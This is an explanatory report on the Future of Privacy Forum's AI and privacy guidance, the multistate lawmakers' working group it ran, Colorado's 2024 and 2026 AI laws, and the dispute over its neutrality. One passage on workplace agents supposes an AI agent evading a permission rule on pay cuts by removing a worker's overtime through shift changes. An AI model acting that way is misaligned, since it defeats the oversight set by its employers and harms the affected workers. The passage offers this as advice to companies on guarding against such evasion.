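The Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Principles for Facial Recognition Technology in Commercial Applications* (2018) tells companies to get express consent before enrolling someone in a facial recognition system or identifying them to strangers. Security systems are exempt. Social networks that suggest names for friends in photos need only give notice and let users opt out. The principles do not cover government use.

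**Brain data.** *Privacy and the Connected Mind* (2021), which the Future of Privacy Forum wrote with IBM, covers brain-computer interfaces, devices that record brain signals or send signals to the brain. One of its recommendations is to give users an on/off control, with a physical switch where practical.

**Schools.** In its 2024 checklist for vetting generative AI tools, FPF advises schools to find out whether a supplier will use student data to train its models. Federal law often lets a school share student records with a supplier without asking parents, but only for the school's purposes, which may not include training a product that the supplier sells to others. Many state laws add further limits.

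**Training data.** Gray and Rice recommend that developers remove identifying details from personal data or apply privacy-enhancing technologies before training, where feasible. One such technology, differential privacy, adds random noise during training so that no single person's record has much effect on the model. Too much noise makes the model less accurate.

Gray and Rice set out five levels of authority for AI agents in the workplace. At the first level, a human controls the whole task. At the second, the AI advises and a human decides. An agent may act with prior approval at the third, subject to later review at the fourth, and on its own within set limits at the fifth. In their examples, software may rank job candidates but not dismiss anyone, and it needs approval before it processes payroll.

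They also advise companies to check that an agent cannot use a lightly supervised action to get around a stricter rule. For instance, an agent that needs permission to cut someone's pay might be free to change shifts, so it could lower that person's earnings by removing their overtime.

### Does the guidance change what companies do?

There is little evidence that FPF's guidance changes what companies do. The companies that spoke to Berrick do assess their AI systems, but they cited legal duties, business risks and their own governance norms as reasons. Many might have done the same without FPF. On ADP's careers site, a speaker who worked on the 2023 hiring practices suggests that companies can use their compliance to win clients. That gives companies a reason to adopt the practices, but also to exaggerate how well they follow them.

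FPF has more of a record on student privacy. In 2014 it launched the Student Privacy Pledge with a software trade group, and hundreds of education companies signed. Because the companies made their promises publicly, regulators could act against those that broke them. In 2022, after a breach at Illuminate Education exposed student records, FPF concluded that the company had not encrypted all its data as promised. It removed Illuminate from the pledge and referred it to the FTC and state attorneys general. Breaking the pledge therefore had consequences that ignoring FPF's AI guidance does not, though in this case they came after the records were exposed. FPF retired the pledge in 2025.

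Facial recognition is a less encouraging case. FPF's 2018 principles exempted a kind of photo tagging that Facebook already offered. Illinois law was stricter than the principles and required written consent before a company collected face data. Users sued, and Facebook settled for $650 million without admitting wrongdoing.

But laws also need enforcement. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for the bias audits that New York City's hiring law requires them to publish, and found only 18 audits. Some of the other employers may not have used software that the law covers, but outsiders had no way to tell.

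The main objection to FPF's guidance is that companies help write the standards for their own products, through an organisation that depends largely on corporate money. FPF's 2023 recommended practices for AI in hiring partly support this objection. They cite BSA, a software trade group, on the division of duties between developers and employers, and a paper on Workday's website on impact assessments. But they also draw on principles from civil rights groups and guidance from federal regulators.

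FPF can reply that people who build and buy these systems know which rules will work. For example, a developer often has no right to see an employer's applicant data, so if a rule made only the developer responsible for testing, its tests would miss bias that appears only at that employer. Companies may also admit problems to FPF that they would hide from a regulator, as some of Berrick's anonymous interviews suggest.

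Working with companies can also produce a standard stricter than the minimum. In 2016, a process run by the US Commerce Department produced facial recognition guidelines that did not require consent. Privacy groups had walked out the year before, and a critic quoted by Biometric Update said, "Industry can and must do better." FPF's 2018 principles required companies to get consent before identifying someone to strangers. FPF presented the principles to Congress in testimony published by the House Oversight Democrats, but Congress has not made them law.

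Voluntary practices sometimes become law. The AI risk framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, is voluntary, but Colorado's 2024 AI law offered some legal protection to companies that followed the framework. FPF's hiring practices draw on the same framework. Who helps to write a voluntary standard matters more if lawmakers may later copy it. Gray and Rice thank experts from four software companies, the general counsel of a fifth and a lawyer at a private firm, but no union or group that represents job applicants.

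## State AI laws and the dispute over FPF's neutrality

Until February 2025, FPF convened the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a network of state lawmakers whose leading members sponsored some of the most disputed AI bills in the United States. Critics accused FPF of steering those bills, but FPF said it had only run the meetings.

### The Working Group

James Maroney, the Connecticut state senator who sits on the Leadership Council of FPF's AI centre, announced his plan for a multistate AI working group in May 2023. More than 60 lawmakers began meeting that September, and by October 2024 the group had over 200 members from at least 45 states, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. Maroney said the group grew out of earlier work on state privacy laws. Technology companies had complained about having to follow different rules in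 each state, and he hoped lawmakers could agree on common definitions before writing their AI bills.

Maroney chaired a steering committee of seven Democratic lawmakers, three Republicans and an official from California's privacy agency. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) called itself a "neutral facilitator" when it announced the expanded group. The committee chose the topics, and FPF helped it find speakers. The group alternated between open sessions with outside experts and closed sessions for lawmakers and their staff.

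FPF set some limits on its own role. Its *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* explains that attendees could not share details of the discussions, even with other FPF staff. FPF's corporate members had no contact with the group unless the committee invited one to speak as an expert. The group did not endorse bills, though individual lawmakers could publish their own model bills.

In an open letter published by the IAPP in December 2024, about 60 lawmakers from 32 states promised draft model bills by early January. The first belief they listed was that strong consumer privacy laws should be the basis of state AI policy. Polonetsky had argued the same that summer, but several signatories had been writing privacy laws for years, so the agreement is weak evidence that FPF had persuaded them.

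### Colorado's two laws

Maroney's AI bill failed in Connecticut in 2024 after the governor threatened a veto. Pluribus News reported that the bill became the model for the 2024 Colorado Act, whose sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, also sat on the steering committee. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations. Legislators later postponed it to 30 June 2026, then replaced it before that date.

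Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Morrison Foerster (2026) and other law firms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* gives the date as 15 May, but its comparison of the two laws is useful.

| | 2024 Colorado Act | 2026 Colorado Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision |
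| Employment | Many decisions about workers | Hiring only, as FPF reads it |
| Developer's duties | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination; disclose possible biases; report discrimination to the attorney general | Give deployers a general statement of intended uses, training data and known limitations |
| Deployer's duties | Take reasonable care; run a risk programme; assess each system yearly; report discrimination | Give notice before use and an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision; keep records for three years |
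| Appeal to a human | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; compliance creates a presumption of reasonable care | Attorney general, after 60 days to fix a violation |

The 2026 Act is broader in some respects. It drops an exemption for small deployers and covers decisions that delay or alter someone's access to a service, as well as those that deny it.

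Suppose a Denver company receives 1,000 applications for one job. A vendor's tool scores every résumé, and a recruiter reads only the top 50. The 950 rejected applicants include a 60-year-old with a long career and several degrees. The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* describes a similar case. Michelle Daily, an attorney and veterinarian, could not get an interview for scientific-writing jobs, and a career coach told her that AI programs were rejecting her for too much experience and an unusual range of degrees.

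Under the 2024 Act, the vendor would have had to tell the company about the tool's possible biases. The company would have had to assess the tool every year for discrimination, including by age, and report any it found. It would also have had to give the rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision, a way to correct her data and, where feasible, an appeal to a person.

The 2026 Act still covers the tool, because ranking applicants affects who gets the job. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lets the company give advance notice through a link near the application form. After rejecting the applicant, the company must describe the decision and the tool's role in it. She can ask for the tool's name, its developer and the kinds of data it used. She can correct a wrong graduation date but not the score.

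She can also ask for a review by a trained person who has authority to overturn the result and does not simply defer to the tool. A company with 950 rejected applicants may respond that such reviews are not commercially reasonable. Daily said the new law was "not ideal" but would have made a difference in her case.

The 2026 Act does not require anyone to test the tool for age bias. The applicant can still sue under existing discrimination law, and she would learn from the company's explanation which software to investigate. But to prove a pattern, she would need to know how the tool treats other older applicants. The yearly assessment might have produced those figures, but they may not exist under the 2026 Act.

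The replacement settles some questions the earlier law left open. In *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, the policy writer Dean Ball (2025) asked whether the earlier law would cover an employer who filtered résumés with ChatGPT, and answered "Maybe!" The 2026 Act covers an employer who has a chatbot rank résumés, but not one who uses it only to summarise them for a human reader. Ball also asked about algorithms that determine who sees a job advertisement, and the 2026 Act exempts advertising.

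### Why Colorado changed course

FPF attributes the change to several pressures. Industry groups said small businesses could not afford the compliance work. Other states failed to pass similar laws, which left Colorado on its own as the national mood turned against regulation. Labour, consumer and civil rights groups defended the 2024 Act, and negotiations failed in 2025. Polis then convened a working group to draft a compromise.

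FPF also suggests that companies wanted different things from the law. A large, cautious firm may prefer detailed duties because it can show that it met them, while a start-up may prefer to spend nothing upfront and risk having to defend itself in court. According to FPF, Polis sided with the start-ups.

FPF found that the 2024 Act borrowed heavily from privacy law. Its test for a consequential decision, a "material, legal, or similarly significant effect", came from the Colorado Privacy Act, as did many of its exemptions. Polis's office moved away from this language when it drafted the replacement.

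However, the 2026 Act breaks only partly with privacy law. It applies only to technology that processes personal data, as the Colorado Privacy Act defines it, and relies on that law's right to correct errors. It also extends the right to job applicants and employees, whom the privacy law excludes. This is close to what Polonetsky recommends.

Pressure grew in the final weeks when Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the 2024 Act (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex while exempting some efforts to promote diversity. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's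 xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026).

The 2026 Act removed the duty that xAI and the government had challenged, so much of the case may now be moot. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) still warned that the litigation could delay the new law. The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect, so companies could have very little time between the final rules and their first obligations. FPF wrote that the attorney general "may" make rules, but the statute uses "shall".

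### The accusations against FPF

By early 2025 lawmakers in about a dozen states were considering bills like Colorado's. On 24 January Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, challenged Polonetsky on social media about FPF's role in the bills. Ball made a fuller case three weeks later, pointing out that the bills often used identical wording, that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced one, and that FPF staff had written supportive articles about them. Legislators had also publicly thanked FPF staff. Ball conceded that nobody could say who had "led" the drafting, but he did not believe FPF had been entirely neutral.

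He also argued that FPF's role was largely to bring European technology rules to American states. His best evidence was the list in Virginia's bill of systems that do not count as high-risk, such as those that perform "a narrow procedural task". The EU AI Act has almost the same list.

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, went further in an opinion article for Fox News (2025). He wrote that FPF was drafting state bills to keep President Biden's AI policy alive and that federal agencies had committed nearly $5 million to the organization over three fiscal years. The article gives no evidence that FPF drafted any bill.

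Polonetsky replied on 25 February in a statement from the Future of Privacy Forum, saying that FPF had played no role in the Texas bill and had taken no position on it. The bill's sponsor, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, had worked on it with a conservative Texas think tank. Polonetsky also said that no federal grants had paid for FPF's state work and that FPF did not try to import European regulation. He agreed with Vice President JD Vance that Europe's model would not work in the United States. He then withdrew FPF from the Working Group, saying that misperceptions about the group could damage FPF's reputation for non-partisanship.

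The withdrawal did not satisfy Senator Ted Cruz. In the April letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he wrote that FPF had edited an old press release about its grants from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. FPF had originally written in the title that the grants would "Advance White House Executive Order of Artificial Intelligence". After President Trump revoked that order and told agencies to end "equity-related" grants, FPF changed the title to refer to privacy-enhancing technologies and removed references to equity.

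Cruz also listed comments on AI that FPF had sent to six federal bodies, on subjects including political advertising, transport and the labelling of synthetic content. He asked for the names of FPF's registered lobbyists, lists of its AI meetings and its communications about the grants, all by 21 April.

FPF does not appear to have published an answer, and the committee does not appear to have published any findings. It is unclear whether the agencies let the grants run for their full term.

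The edited press release is embarrassing for FPF because it suggests the organisation changed how it described its work to suit a new administration. It does not show that the grants paid for work on state bills. The federal comments are evidence that FPF has opinions, as Polonetsky had already acknowledged, but think tanks routinely respond when agencies ask for public comment.

### Who wrote the bills?

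The best-documented corporate influence on the state bills came from Workday, a software company that also helped FPF write its guidance on hiring tools. In 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* compared a confidential model bill from Workday with bills in six states and found closely matching passages. Maroney confirmed that he considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model. A Workday executive presented the company's approach to Maroney's multistate group that March.

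Workday's model bill covered only tools that were the "controlling factor" in a decision. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law", because an employer could say that a person always made the final choice. The bill also relied on companies' own impact assessments instead of independent audits and gave workers no right to sue.

Maroney rejected the charge that he was promoting bills written by industry. He told Fortune (2024) that industry groups were spending money to defeat his bill and that one had bought advertisements against it. Both accounts can be true, since companies that sell hiring software may welcome a mild law while other technology companies may oppose any law.

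*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a study for the ACLU and Brown University, tested the copying more systematically. It compared 1,804 state and federal AI bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, sentence by sentence, with three model bills. It classed a bill as "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences had a close match in the bill. Nine bills met this standard for Workday's model: three from 2023, five from 2024 and one from early 2025. None of the nine came from Colorado, Texas or Virginia, and Maroney's Connecticut bill fell below the threshold.

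This weakens the claim that Workday wrote the Working Group's bills, but it does not rule out a smaller influence. The researchers used only the latest version of each bill, so they would have missed a passage that Maroney borrowed and later removed. They also shortened very long bills before comparing them. The Communications Workers of America, a union, defines "Workday Bills" more loosely and lists them in at least 11 states, including Colorado and Connecticut (CWA, 2026).

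Pham and colleagues did not compare the Working Group's bills with each other, so their study cannot test Ball's main claim about shared wording. That claim is probably right, but the wording has a simpler explanation than secret drafting by FPF. Maroney set up the group so that states could agree on common language, and Colorado modeled its bill on his. Lawmakers can also copy the EU AI Act without FPF's help.

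Ball's point about European influence still has some merit. The Colorado Privacy Act's phrase about "legal or similarly significant" effects echoes the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, so European wording reached Colorado through privacy law whether or not FPF was involved.

The group also heard from people who thought the bills were too weak. In January 2025 EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, presented its criticisms of the Connecticut and Texas bills and urged lawmakers to close loopholes and let individuals sue (EPIC 2025). The Consumer Federation of America gave similar testimony on those two bills and on a "multi-state framework" (*CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers*). These invitations are good evidence that companies did not control the agenda. They also show that the group examined particular bills in detail while FPF was running it.

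Maroney later said in Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills* that FPF had been "purely providing administrative support". That understates FPF's role, since it helped choose the speakers and had also commented on Maroney's 2024 bill in its own name. Polonetsky's specific denial covered only the Texas bill. For Connecticut and Colorado, he relied on the general statement that lawmakers set the agenda.

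No public evidence shows that FPF wrote any of these bills. Its neutrality is harder to judge because the critics disagreed about which positions it should be neutral between. FPF listened to companies and consumer groups that wanted different AI laws. Thierer and Ball, however, doubted that states should pass such laws at all, and a group formed to coordinate legislation makes legislation more likely. FPF could therefore have treated all the participants fairly and still have helped those who wanted states to legislate.

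### After the withdrawal

That spring, Virginia's governor vetoed one of the bills and Capriglione cut back the Texas bill, according to R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*. Maroney said the Working Group was "on pause" until it found another organisation to support it.

Since then, other organisations have brought lawmakers together. Princeton University held the first session of its State AI Policy Forum on 26 September 2025. *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025) describes a format much like FPF's, with a steering committee of legislators and confidential discussions, though attendance is by invitation. Future Caucus, which works with young legislators, convenes a separate national task force.

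FPF still analyses state bills, and in 2025 it followed 210 that could affect private companies. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) found that lawmakers had moved from sweeping frameworks to narrower rules based on transparency. The 2026 Colorado Act continued this trend seven months later.

Companion chatbots, which hold personal or emotional conversations with users, became one of the main subjects of these narrower laws. FKKS's *Everything You Need to Know About U.S. AI Legislation and Regulation*, a set of slides from the IAPP and FPF, sums up the states' priorities for 2026 as "Chatbots, chatbots, chatbots". California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026 and which FPF has analysed, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to software if they might otherwise be misled. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal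 thoughts, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue, a remedy consumer groups had failed to get in Colorado.

Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Members of the former Working Group began gathering signatures against it, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in April 2026 the department joined xAI's case against Colorado.

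Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot follow a different AI law in every state. Polonetsky shares that worry but offered another remedy. In his February 2025 statement, he wrote that the Working Group could help states avoid "a patchwork of conflicting and discordant AI laws", which he considered especially important without a federal standard. In its analysis of the 2026 Colorado Act, FPF also finds value in letting states try different approaches. It expects Colorado to provide evidence on whether automated decisions need their own detailed rules or whether transparency and existing law are enough. Much of that evidence would be lost if Congress displaced the Act.
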